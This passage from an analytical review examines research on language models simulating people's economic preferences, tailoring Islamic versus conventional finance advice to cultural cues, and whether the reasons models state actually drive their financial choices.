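| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

All five models required the most money in Europe, and all but Mistral required the least in Africa. The amounts required by DeepSeek and GLM, both Chinese models, closely followed average income. Economists often value time by what a person could earn in it, and by that standard the two models' rankings were broadly correct. However, both required too little in every South American country with data, relative to the overall trend with GDP per person.

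The patience scores are the only measure here of how people trade money against time, and they explained less than a third of the variation for every model. R² also does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative. More patient people should accept less money for waiting, but people in rich countries tend to be both more patient and better paid, so the weak link with patience may only reflect income.

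The study cannot show whether the averages are right, because it has no human answers to the same question. Research on travel time cited by He and colleagues allows a rough check, since it values an hour at about a quarter of after-tax hourly pay. By that rule, DeepSeek's European price implies after-tax pay of about $26 an hour, which is plausible for the richer countries, while Claude's implies over $80. The difference between sitting in a waiting room and traveling cannot explain a gap this large.

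Rewording the prompt also changed some models' prices drastically. Mistral's continental averages ranged from $9 to $18 in two versions, but in the third, which described the same situation in slightly different words, it required $25 in all 193 countries. Claude also required $25 in most countries in that version. GLM's and DeepSeek's prices changed much less.

The researchers raised estimates below $1 to $1 and lowered those above $25 to $25, which hides some differences. GLM's average for Africa is close to the $1 minimum, so the study shows little about how GLM ranks African countries. The study also collected only one price per country for each model and prompt, so it did not test whether models reproduce the spread among a country's residents.

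### A simulated Global Preference Survey

The largest test so far, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, simulated the Global Preference Survey for about 70,000 of the original respondents, across 74 countries and 42 languages. Each prompt used the local language and currency and gave one person's age, gender, region, country and view of their own abilities.

The researchers describe eight models, but they count GPT-4o mini twice, once in local languages and once in English only. The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, two versions of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers collected the answers between August 2024 and October 2025.

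Within countries, simulated people who took more risks tended to correspond to real people who took more risks, and the same was true of patience, but the relationship was weak. On average across the survey's six traits, a difference of one unit between two simulated people went with a difference of only 0.09 units between the real ones. This fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for age, gender and self-rated ability, so most of the match came from broad differences between such groups.

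The models did worse at ranking countries. In the real survey, people in richer countries are more patient, with a correlation of 0.63 between patience and GDP per person. In the simulations, this correlation ranged from −0.29 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.29 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o reproduced 13 of 35 published findings about differences between countries, and GPT-4o mini reproduced only one. The survey's data and main results have been public for years, so the models may well have seen them in training. If they did, a role-play prompt was not enough to make them use that information.

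English prompts seemed to help here too. GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 findings when it answered in English and one when it answered in local languages. This fits the results from Nanjing and Hong Kong, but the comparison is flawed because the researchers used machine translation for almost all the local-language prompts, and a programming error during the first run made the model answer again whenever it gave a zero on certain questions.

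The models also failed to reproduce the spread of answers within each country. On average, they gave only a quarter as many distinct values for each trait as the real respondents did. On the question about trust, which has 11 possible answers, the most varied model used about seven in a typical country. Counting distinct values is a crude way to measure spread, since a few answers could be far apart, but the gap appeared for every model and every trait.

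Most of the models also exaggerated differences between groups. Women in the real survey were slightly more altruistic than men, and the gap was about four times as large in GPT-4o's answers. A simulated population can have too little variety overall and still make men and women, or people with different abilities, seem more different than they are.

A model that matches the survey may not match what people do when real money is at stake. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues compared answers to the survey's questions with paid choices by almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many of the questions predicted the paid choices, but the relationship varied in strength and was sometimes weak.

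### Why an average can predict individuals well

A more recent model has predicted Americans' choices well. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The lives differed in features such as income, lifespan and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a participant's choices better than another participant's did. It also valued several of these features similarly to the participants.

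A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information about how individuals differ. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the first life will agree with 70% of people. GPT-5.4's result is therefore good evidence that the model can often identify what most Americans prefer, but the result does not show that the model could reproduce the disagreement among them.

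The result also may not hold in other countries. In the simulated preference survey, the models' answers matched people's answers more closely in richer countries with more developed digital infrastructure, so the United States is probably one of the easier countries to simulate.

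## When a user's culture is signalled, does the advice change, and is it still correct?

Advising a Saudi borrower is a different task from imitating one. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) shows that a financial question can have two correct answers, using the example of a borrower in Riyadh who asks what happens if he is late with a loan payment. Under the standards of AAOIFI, which sets rules for Islamic finance, he pays a penalty that goes to charity, and the debt does not grow. Under Regulation Z, an American rule on consumer credit, he pays the lender late fees and accrued interest.

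The two answers differ in more than cultural framing, because he would owe a different amount under each, and framing alone doesn't change the payoffs. If he already has the loan, his contract determines which answer applies, whatever his religion. If he is still looking for one, the answer depends on the kind of loan he wants.

Elbadry and colleagues wanted to know whether a cultural cue changes the framework a model chooses, and whether the model then gets that framework's rules right. Each question in their main test has four possible answers:

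- correct under Islamic finance
- incorrect, but presented as Islamic finance
- correct under conventional finance
- incorrect, but presented as conventional finance

The incorrect answers cite the same standards as the correct ones and sound equally authoritative, but each contains two or three substantive errors. One incorrect Islamic answer requires a 30% deposit and makes the client liable for damage that occurs before the client takes possession. Neither rule is in the standard that the answer cites. A test with only one answer per framework would miss such errors, because it would count any Islamic answer as a success.

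### How the test works

The researchers started with 811 questions from SAHM, an expert-checked Arabic collection on Islamic finance. They kept 304 to which Islamic and conventional finance give different answers. They dropped 78 of the others because the Islamic and conventional answers had the same economic result under different names.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each question without words that would reveal the framework, such as *murabaha*, a sale at a disclosed markup that Islamic banks use instead of lending at interest. It also translated the questions and the correct Islamic answers into English and wrote the other three answers. Experts in Islamic and conventional finance checked its work at each stage.

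The cultural cue was a short statement placed before the question, such as "I am a Muslim." The test had 50 versions of this opening. Two were controls, one with no cue and one with a neutral placeholder, and the rest mentioned a name, religion, place, job or a combination of these. A model screened out pairings of openings and questions that made no sense, such as an institutional investor asking about a personal credit card, which left about 39 openings per question.

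Elbadry and colleagues tested 12 models in English and Arabic. Three were among the most capable available in late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them. The other nine were open models from 2024 and early 2025 with 4 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Three of the nine (ALLaM, Fanar and SILMA) specialize in Arabic.

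### Which framework do models choose?

Without a cue, most models usually chose conventional answers. The nine open models chose an Islamic answer for between 3% and 18% of the English questions, Sonnet for 28% and Gemini for 41%, but Opus did so for 84%. The models chose Islamic answers more often on topics with well-known Islamic products, such as *sukuk* (Islamic bonds), than on topics such as guarantees or letters of credit, where the frameworks differ mainly in their rules.

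Every model chose Islamic answers more often in Arabic. Sonnet's share of Islamic answers rose from 28% to 82% when only the language changed, a much larger effect than most of the cues had.

The next table shows how much some cues changed the share of Islamic answers in English, averaged over the 12 models. Comparisons between cues are approximate because the researchers did not use every cue with every question.

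| Cue | Change in Islamic answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "I want a Shariah-compliant option" | +66 |
| Works at an Islamic bank | +62 |
| "I am a Muslim" | +49 |
| Has just paid zakat, a religious tax for charity | +30 |
| Lives in Riyadh | +24 |
| Muslim man's name such as Abdulrahman | +13 |
| Arab Christian man's name such as Boutros | +5 |
| "I am a Christian" | +5 |
| Works at a conventional bank | −5 |
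| "I follow no religion" | −11 |

The request had the largest effect, as it should, since it is the only cue in which the user states what they want. The job at an Islamic bank had nearly as large an effect. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this to the word "Islamic", because jobs that involve Islamic finance less obviously, such as trading commodities, had almost no effect. But the models may also have reasonably inferred that someone who works at an Islamic bank could well be asking about its products.

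Mentioning that they pay zakat had about 60% of the effect of saying "I am a Muslim", so users can change the framework a model applies by mentioning a religious practice in passing. Names had a much smaller effect. The researchers conclude that models treat Arab ethnicity as a sign of interest in Islamic finance, because Arab Christian names raised the share of Islamic answers. The evidence for this is weak. Arab Christian men's names raised the share by 5 percentage points, about as much as Arab names with no religious meaning, and Arab Christian women's names had no significant effect.

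The statement "I am a Christian" led to a clearer error. It increased the share of Islamic answers by about 22 points in the two largest open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, but reduced it by about 13 points in the three most capable models. The two open models apparently responded to the mention of religion without distinguishing between religions.

Cues towards conventional finance look weak in the table, and Elbadry and colleagues conclude that none of them reliably moves a model from its default. But the 12 models chose Islamic answers only about 20% of the time without a cue, so a cue could lower the average by at most 20 points but raise it by 80. The 11-point drop after "I follow no religion" is more than half of the largest possible drop. A fairer comparison would use models that give Islamic answers about half the time without a cue, or Opus, which mostly gives them.

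### Is the answer still correct?

To measure accuracy separately from the choice of framework, the researchers calculated an error rate within each framework. For Islamic finance, it is

incorrect Islamic answers / all Islamic answers

Conventional answers do not enter into it, so a model that rarely chooses Islamic finance can still have a high Islamic error rate.

When asked for a Shariah-compliant option, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 14B chose an Islamic answer about 97% of the time. They would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only one answer per framework. But 57% of Gemma's Islamic answers and 66% of Qwen's were wrong, so Gemma answered only about 42% of all the questions correctly and Qwen about 33%. The researchers call this failure the "stereotype trap", in which the model moves to the framework that the cue suggests and then picks a wrong rule within it.

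The table shows results for all 12 models when given the same request in English. The last column combines the other two, using unrounded rates.

| Model | Islamic answers | Error rate within Islamic finance | Correct Islamic answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 6% | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 8% | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 11% | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 57% | 41 |
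| Qwen2.5 14B | 97% | 66% | 33 |
| ALLaM 7B | 74% | 57% | 32 |
| Fanar 9B | 77% | 60% | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 69% | 29 |
| SILMA 9B | 90% | 70% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 69% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 79% | 14 |

The three most capable models followed the request and usually got the rule right. Elbadry and colleagues say that neither a model's size nor training in Arabic solves the problem. The results for ALLaM, Fanar and SILMA support the claim about Arabic training. The claim about size is doubtful, because the largest open model tested has only 27 billion parameters, and the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer errors than the smaller ones.

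A second measure, the trap coefficient, compares the change in accuracy with the change in framework:

change in the share of correct answers / change in the share of Islamic answers

Here a correct answer can be Islamic or conventional. If a cue makes a model choose more Islamic answers, a negative coefficient means that the cue also lowers the model's accuracy. The researchers' counts for 48 questions about shares, bonds and partnerships illustrate this.

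| Model and cue | Correct Islamic | Incorrect Islamic | Correct conventional | Incorrect conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no cue | 1 | 1 | 42 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, request | 17 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no cue | 5 | 3 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, request | 13 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma's answers using the Islamic framework rose from 2 to 46, and its correct answers fell from 43 to 19. Its trap coefficient on these questions is therefore −24/44, or about −0.55, meaning that it lost roughly 55 correct answers for every 100 that moved to the Islamic framework. Qwen's coefficient is −28/40, or −0.70.

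Whether this makes the advice worse depends on what the user wants. Gemma's 42 correct conventional answers were almost useless to someone who would accept only an Islamic product. For that person, the request raised the number of usable answers from 1 to 17, but also produced 29 misleading ones. For someone who mentioned being Muslim but would have accepted a conventional product, the move to Islamic finance replaced mostly correct answers with mostly incorrect ones.

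### Did the cue cause the errors?

The error rate within Islamic finance also rose after the request, from 33% to 57% for Gemma 3 27B. That increase is hard to interpret because, without a cue, Gemma gave only about 12 Islamic answers to the 304 questions, of which about 4 were wrong. Those 12 may have been unusually easy, so the request probably exposed gaps in Gemma's knowledge that its default to conventional finance had hidden.

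Two smaller sets of questions support this explanation. On 64 questions with a conventional answer but no separate Islamic one, the open models were right 80% to 85% of the time, so they were not generally bad at finance. On 41 questions about purely Islamic institutions, such as charitable endowments, 52% to 58% of their Islamic answers were wrong, even though there was no competing conventional rule. The type of cue made little difference. Across eight cues, from a name to a direct request, the open models' Islamic error rate stayed between 52% and 68%.

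Missing knowledge may not explain all the errors, though. A model that recognized the two Islamic answers and picked one at random would be wrong half the time. After the request, all nine open models were wrong more than half the time, so something made them more likely to choose the incorrect answers.

Part of the gap between the open models' error rates in the two frameworks may come from how the answers were produced. The correct Islamic answers came from SAHM, while Sonnet wrote the incorrect ones to be as plausible as possible, and models may prefer text that another model wrote. This problem would not arise for conventional finance, where Sonnet wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. When GPT-4o wrote new answers for 50 of the questions, the error rates hardly changed, so Sonnet's style is probably not the cause, though a general preference for machine-written text is harder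 to rule out.

Sonnet helped write the test and also took it. This does not seem to have given it a large advantage, since it had the highest Islamic error rate of the three most capable models. Leaving out its results did not change the ranking of the cues.

A more serious problem is that each question presented its answers in only one order. In Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct Islamic answer 53% of the time when it was option B and less than 1% of the time when it was any other option, so the model was probably choosing B regardless of the content. Other models also had position preferences, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with all 24 possible orders. These preferences could account for some of the open models' errors, but the gap between 11% and 57% is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for them.

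### What happens inside the models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. Elbadry and colleagues examined these states in eight of the open models, using questions where the model gave the correct conventional answer without a cue and an incorrect Islamic answer with one.

First, they ran the question with the cue but replaced the state at one layer with the state from a run without the cue. If the model went back to its original answer, the one it gave without the cue, the state at that layer already contained its choice. Replacing an early layer made no difference, so the choice came later. Beyond a point 55% to 84% of the way through the model, the replacement restored the original answer in 59% to 100% of cases. Replacing a very late layer largely copies over the finished answer, so success there is unsurprising. The depth of the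 turning point is more informative. It was similar for different cues in the same model but varied between models.

Elbadry and colleagues also decoded each layer's state as if it were the final layer's, to see which answer scored higher. In six of the eight models, the correct Islamic answer scored higher than the incorrect one at some earlier layer, then lower at a later one. In the two Gemma 3 models, it never scored higher. The researchers conclude that most of the models encoded the correct answer but suppressed it, while the Gemma 3 models lacked it.

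The first method provides stronger evidence than the second because it involves changing the model's processing and observing the result. An early lead in the second method could reflect a passing resemblance between words, so it does not establish that a model had learned the rule. Models whose turning point came later also made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.78), but with only eight models, this could easily have another explanation.

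If the models lack the rules, developers need to train them on the text of the standards to fix the problem. If the models have the rules but don't apply them, a change in later tuning might be enough. The researchers favor training on more regulatory text. Gold trading, which has some of the most precisely codified rules in Islamic finance, was the only topic in Arabic on which all three Arabic models improved after the request.

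They also suggest that models may default to the conventional framework because they are more accurate in it. They did not test this directly, and their results do not fit it very well. Without a cue, Gemini made fewer errors within Islamic finance than Opus (2% compared with 10%) but chose it half as often. Among the eight open models, the error rate after a request was unrelated to the default.

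### Should a model adapt to a user's culture?

Few people would object to a model following an explicit request for an Islamic product, but people disagree about whether it should act on weaker cues, such as a name, a city or a mention of Ramadan, which the user may not have meant as an instruction. Elbadry and colleagues take no position on when a model should act on these cues.

*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should adapt to a user's culture because they already answer from a narrow, mostly Western point of view, which overlooks many users and erodes their trust. On this view, giving everyone the same answer is not neutral. A Muslim who wants to avoid interest and asks an open model how to finance a house will usually be told about conventional loans. She has to know that an alternative exists and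 ask for it, while a neighbor who wants an ordinary mortgage gets a useful answer at once.

Plum and colleagues also argue that not every cultural leaning in a model is harmful, because users sometimes need a particular cultural perspective. But they do not want models to tailor answers to users' names. By their criteria, a model should explain which norm it is applying, recognize that people within a culture differ, and ask for clarification when the situation is unclear.

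The case against adapting starts from the duties of a financial adviser. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* found that models readily add religious language to financial emails, and it argues that clients expect an adviser to be neutral. It warns that a model which assumes a client's religion may offend the client, expose the firm to regulatory risk and leave out suitable products. Religious belief is also an unreliable guide to what people buy. In the research the paper reviews, Muslims who were more religious were more likely to take out Islamic insurance only in some groups.

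Adapting advice to a user's identity can also mean giving some people narrower advice. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models gave men more complex tax and estate planning advice, including advice on trusts, and gave women narrower suggestions for saving tax. A model could present this difference as sensitivity to the user's circumstances. In the Islamic finance test, users of an open model who mentioned being Muslim were more likely to get an incorrect rule than those who didn't, and would have had trouble noticing because the wrong answers cited real standards.

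Supporters of adaptation can reply that a conventional default is also a guess, because it assumes the user wants conventional finance. Whether that guess is better than one based on a cultural cue depends on where the user lives. Islamic banks have about 75% of the market in Saudi Arabia, according to figures that Elbadry and colleagues cite, so a model that knows only that a user lives in Riyadh might reasonably begin with Islamic products.

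This reasoning can easily go wrong. In the same figures, Islamic banks have about 33% of the market in Malaysia and 5% in Egypt, although most people in both countries are Muslim. Market share is an imperfect measure of what people want, because some may have no Islamic bank nearby, but a model that assumed every Muslim in Cairo wanted an Islamic loan would probably be wrong about many of them. The tested models' answers did not match these differences between countries. The share of Islamic answers rose by 16 points for users living in Cairo but only 9 for those in Kuala Lumpur. Users who said they lived in the Gulf and followed no religion still got more Islamic answers than the default, by 13 points.

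### How well does a group describe its members?

A cue can improve a model's guesses on average and still mislead it about individuals. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each person's answers, either with no information about the person or with a profile of details such as age, education, occupation and continent.

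The profile improved five models' predictions but also pulled them towards the typical answers of the person's group. In 81% of cases, GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, predicted answers that were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. When another person from the group took the model's place in the comparison, the figure was about 50%.

Some of this pull is unavoidable, because when a model has no information about a person except their group, the group's typical answer is usually the best prediction. The danger is that an adviser will treat that prediction as a fact about the client.

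Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%, and the other six models' figures fell too. The researchers recommend that models learn from a user's conversations rather than from demographic labels.

That is sensible advice, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because a prediction can move away from the group's average without getting closer to the person's own answers. GPT-5.1's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.61 when it had the demographic profile, 0.58 when it had no information and 0.57 after the investment conversation, so the conversation did not help it predict the person's values. One reason may be that another model wrote the conversations from the same demographic profiles, and they may have contained little about the person's own views. In a check with 80 real conversations,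 most models also moved away from the group's average, but the check did not test whether their predictions became more accurate.

A larger survey directly measured how much people in the same country differ in the answers they want from a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing.

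Most of the replies differed along one of two dimensions from research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. For each request, two replies leaned in opposite directions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B.

In every country, the average person's choices were close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. The distributions looked similar across the five countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. Knowing that someone was Indian rather than French was therefore little help in predicting which reply they would prefer, at least on these topics.

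The survey probably overstates how much individuals differ. Each person's position on a dimension came from only about seven choices, or fewer if they often picked the default reply, so chance alone would have made people look different. The survey is less likely to have missed a large difference between countries, because each national average came from about 3,000 people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked similar because the requests were everyday and not political. Questions about interest or inheritance, where some users follow religious rules, might divide countries more.

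The survey also supports the complaint about a single default. The researchers collected English replies to the same requests from 21 models, and nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. The people outside that range lived in all five countries, so a separate default for each country would still give many of them answers they did not prefer.

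### Asking the user

If defaults and guesses both fail many users, a model can ask. The borrower in Riyadh could tell it who his lender is and give his contract's terms on late payment, which would settle the matter without reference to his religion. Someone looking for a new loan could say whether they want to avoid interest. If the model asks every borrower this, it doesn't have to infer anything from a name, and it will also find users who avoid interest for other reasons.

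It makes sense for a model to ask about a user's religion or traditions only when the answer would change the advice, as it may for someone choosing a mortgage but not for someone asking how compound interest works. Users often want a quick answer, and some may find a question about religion intrusive, especially if they suspect that their name prompted it. A model also cannot ask about every tradition that might matter.

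A model can also give both the conventional answer and the Islamic one, labelling each. Zhang and colleagues found that models can produce a wider range of answers when told to. When models wrote four replies separately, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. When a single prompt asked for four replies with diverse values, this rose to 60%. Offering both answers avoids guessing, but it makes replies longer and requires the model to apply two sets of rules correctly.

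The Islamic finance test could not measure how well asking a clarifying question or offering two answers works, because the models had to pick one of four prepared answers. Neither approach would supply knowledge a model lacks. Even when a user tells Qwen2.5 14B exactly what he wants, it gives an incorrect rule about two thirds of the time. Elbadry and colleagues therefore advise that the open models they tested not be used for Islamic finance unless a qualified adviser reviews the answers.

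## Do the cultural reasons a model gives drive its choice?

Suppose a model advises the man in the Chinese town to give his cousin 1,000 yuan and explains that a smaller gift would make him lose face. The concern for face may have produced the advice, and without it the model would have recommended 600. Or the model might have recommended 1,000 anyway and mentioned face to justify it. Something else, such as a remark in the question about watchful relatives, may also have led the model both to recommend the larger gift and to mention face.

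Counting how often a model cites a reason cannot separate these possibilities, and asking the model what influenced it is also unreliable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that work with both images and text to predict how they would answer without one of the two, then removed that input. In a check with two models and several wordings of the question, the answers changed more than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less in 4. The test did not involve financial decisions, but it suggests that models underestimate how much an input affects their answers.

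To learn whether a reason matters, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the choice changes too.

### An invented example

Imagine that a researcher puts the wedding-gift question to a model 100 times in the same words. The numbers here are invented.

| | Runs | Recommends 1,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions face | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Does not mention face | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All runs | 100 | 54 (54%) |

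All three possibilities predict the gap between 70% and 30%, so the gap alone is not strong evidence that face matters. Since the question never changes, a shared cause would have to be something that varies by chance, such as an opening sentence about the relatives that the model writes only in some runs.

Now the researcher stops the model from appealing to face and runs the question another 100 times. If the model still recommends the larger gift 54% of the time, the appeals to face probably did not produce the choice. They either justified it or had the same cause as the choice. If the rate falls to 30%, the appeals probably produced the extra recommendations, because the model now behaves as it did in the runs where face never came up. A rate of 42% would suggest the appeals account for about half of the extra recommendations.

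A rate of 54% would not show whether face was a justification or a side effect. The researcher could test this by assigning the choice, telling the model to argue for 1,000 yuan in half of the runs and for 600 in the other half. If face comes up mainly in the arguments for 1,000, the model can at least use it as a justification.

However, blocking a reason may disturb the model in other ways. An instruction not to mention face brings up the subject, and it may also push the model towards arithmetic, which favors 600 yuan. The rate could then fall to 30% even if face had never mattered. Or the model might avoid the word and write about embarrassment instead, in which case the rate could stay at 54% even though face did matter. One partial remedy is to compare the result with the effect of an equally long, irrelevant instruction, such as not to mention the weather on the wedding day.

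### Expected value in newer models' reasoning

No published study appears to have tested face in this way, but several have compared other reasons models give with their financial choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. They used 21 settings, eight with tokens and 13 with realistic stories about subjects such as medicine, farming and a pension fund. From each of seven model families, they tested an older and a newer model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.6.

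The researchers also tested what the models chose when gambles came without a story. The setting shifted the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' in 43 of 141. Most of the newer models were also closer to risk neutral, which means choosing whichever option pays more on average.

Two other models then read and sorted all 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. They did not know which model had written each reply. The older models had almost always done the arithmetic. Of the 14 models, 11 stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was usually right. But several older models based their choice on the story instead of that figure more often than their successors did.

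The sorting also covered replies that chose the option with the higher expected value. In all seven families, the newer model's replies were more likely to ignore the story completely. The share that did so rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

If this trend extends to cultural ideas, newer models may disregard face and recommend 600 yuan. But the trend seems weaker in finance. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each departed from their usual behavior only in the pension fund setting, where they became more cautious. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the whole trend and became more cautious in nine of the 13 stories. Given a choice for the pension fund between a certain return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, it noted in one reply that the gamble had the higher average but chose the 6%, because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who could not plan again.

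These results link reasons to choices but don't show that the reasons came first. A model that ignores a story will write nothing about it, whatever process led to its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that written reasoning is a poor guide to how a model decides.

Experiments that vary whether a model explains itself provide better evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they reasoned before answering than when they answered directly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found that asking for an explanation changed models' risky choices. In the 2023 tests described earlier, GPT-4 chose to wait about twice as often when it had to explain itself. Writing out reasons can therefore change a financial choice, but it is less clear whether the particular reasons matter, since writing them may affect the choice only by giving the model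 room to calculate.

### Images that change the choice but not the stated belief

A model's answer can also omit what really influenced its choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), Zheng had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 and a 25% chance of losing $10, and a bad stock had the reverse odds. The models had to judge from past payoffs whether the stock was good or bad.

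If p is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff in dollars is

10p − 5

so it beats the bond only when p is above 80%. For someone who starts with even odds, one gain of $10 raises p to 75%, which still favors the bond. A second gain raises it to 90%, which favors the stock.

Before each choice, the models saw an image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described similar events that it brought to mind. Although the instructions said the image was unrelated to the investment, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values, so nobody could have detected the influence from those probabilities.

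Once Zheng accounted for how positive each description was, the image no longer had a significant effect. Even for the same image, models bought the stock more often after writing a more positive description. The written text may have affected the choice, but Zheng controlled only the images, and each conversation also contained the results of earlier rounds. A recent gain might lead a model both to write a more positive description and to buy the stock.

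In a second experiment, Zheng trained two copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews, one on positive reviews and the other on negative ones. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time and the other chose it 42% of the time, although the reviews contained nothing about investing.

The contrast between beliefs and choices is weakened by the fact that models normally stated their probability after they had invested and seen the payoff, when the image was further back in the conversation. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, both the probability and the choice changed. The images also had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 models.

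None of the images tested a cultural idea, but a cultural cue could work the same way. A mention of a wedding or a festival might make a model more likely to recommend spending, even if every reason it writes down is about interest rates.

### Changing the role, the wording or the internal state

The explanation can also change more than the choice does. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, examines how open models share money. In its version of the dictator game, the other player can refuse an offer, but the divider then keeps everything, so a divider who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the models often offered close to half, while Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

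The researchers first used role-play prompts based on 60 fictional Americans. The assigned person accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. The roles did appear in the explanations. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant, it offered 45% and wrote, "As an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance in my decisions."

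Cook and colleagues interpret this as the model's usual preference for sharing, expressed in an accountant's language. A single reply cannot establish that, especially because this model's offers depended heavily on wording. Without a role, it offered almost nothing when advising a player, but over 40 points more when told to be "Player A". Roles had little effect on most of the other models, which is better evidence. When a model playing a Chinese uncle talks about face, it may still be making the choice it would have made in any role.

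Some of the explanations also don't fit the game. Kathleen's explanation is that her offer gives both players an incentive to accept, but she would keep the whole pot if the other player refused. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended a 40% offer by saying that people commonly accept such offers. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A mistaken reason can still drive a choice, but asking these models for a reason changed their average offers by at most about six percentage points.

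Rewording the game had a much larger effect. In one version, a currency trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer, with the same payoffs as before. Offers fell towards zero, and Meta's two Llama 4 models offered no discount at all. This shows that framing alone can change what a model does with money. The cause is less clear, because the new wording replaced a person with an institution and also hid the resemblance to a famous experiment. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' reasoning that hiding the resemblance mattered.

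Their third method changed the models' internal states. The researchers recorded each model's state when the prompt called it "a fair and equitable agent" and when it called it "a rationally optimizing agent". They then added the difference between these two states to the model's state, at various strengths, while it played. Pushing the state towards self-interest lowered the offers and pushing it towards fairness raised them. Even Gemma 3 shared the money when the push was extreme.

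This is fairly direct evidence that an internal feature related to fairness can drive a financial choice, although pushing the feature strongly may also alter other things. A researcher could look for a similar feature related to face or thrift and test whether it changes the size of a wedding gift.

### Copying what people do

Cultural reasons often take the form of claims about what other people do, such as "relatives here give about 1,000 yuan". In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih examined how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both since replaced by newer models, respond to such claims. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. This choice doesn't show which currency people prefer, since 28 is more than 26. But the models became more likely to accept a sure payment if it was in Tenits,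 and GPT-4o inferred in every reply that people preferred Tenits.

Here the stated reason matches the choice but rests on a false inference. The experiment can't show whether that inference led to the choice, because the researchers' claim could have produced both.

The models copied loss aversion in much the same way. Yechiam and Tarabeih described to them a fictional experiment in which people accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. In half of the runs, the people in the description avoided losses, and in the other half they pursued gains. The table shows how heavily the models then weighed a loss relative to a gain of the same size, where 1 means they weighed both equally.

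| People described | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 who avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 who avoided losses | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 who pursued gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 who pursued gains | 1.07 | 0.93 |

A sample of 43 people had almost as much influence as one of more than 10,000. If the choice had reflected an understanding of the evidence, the smaller sample would have had less influence.

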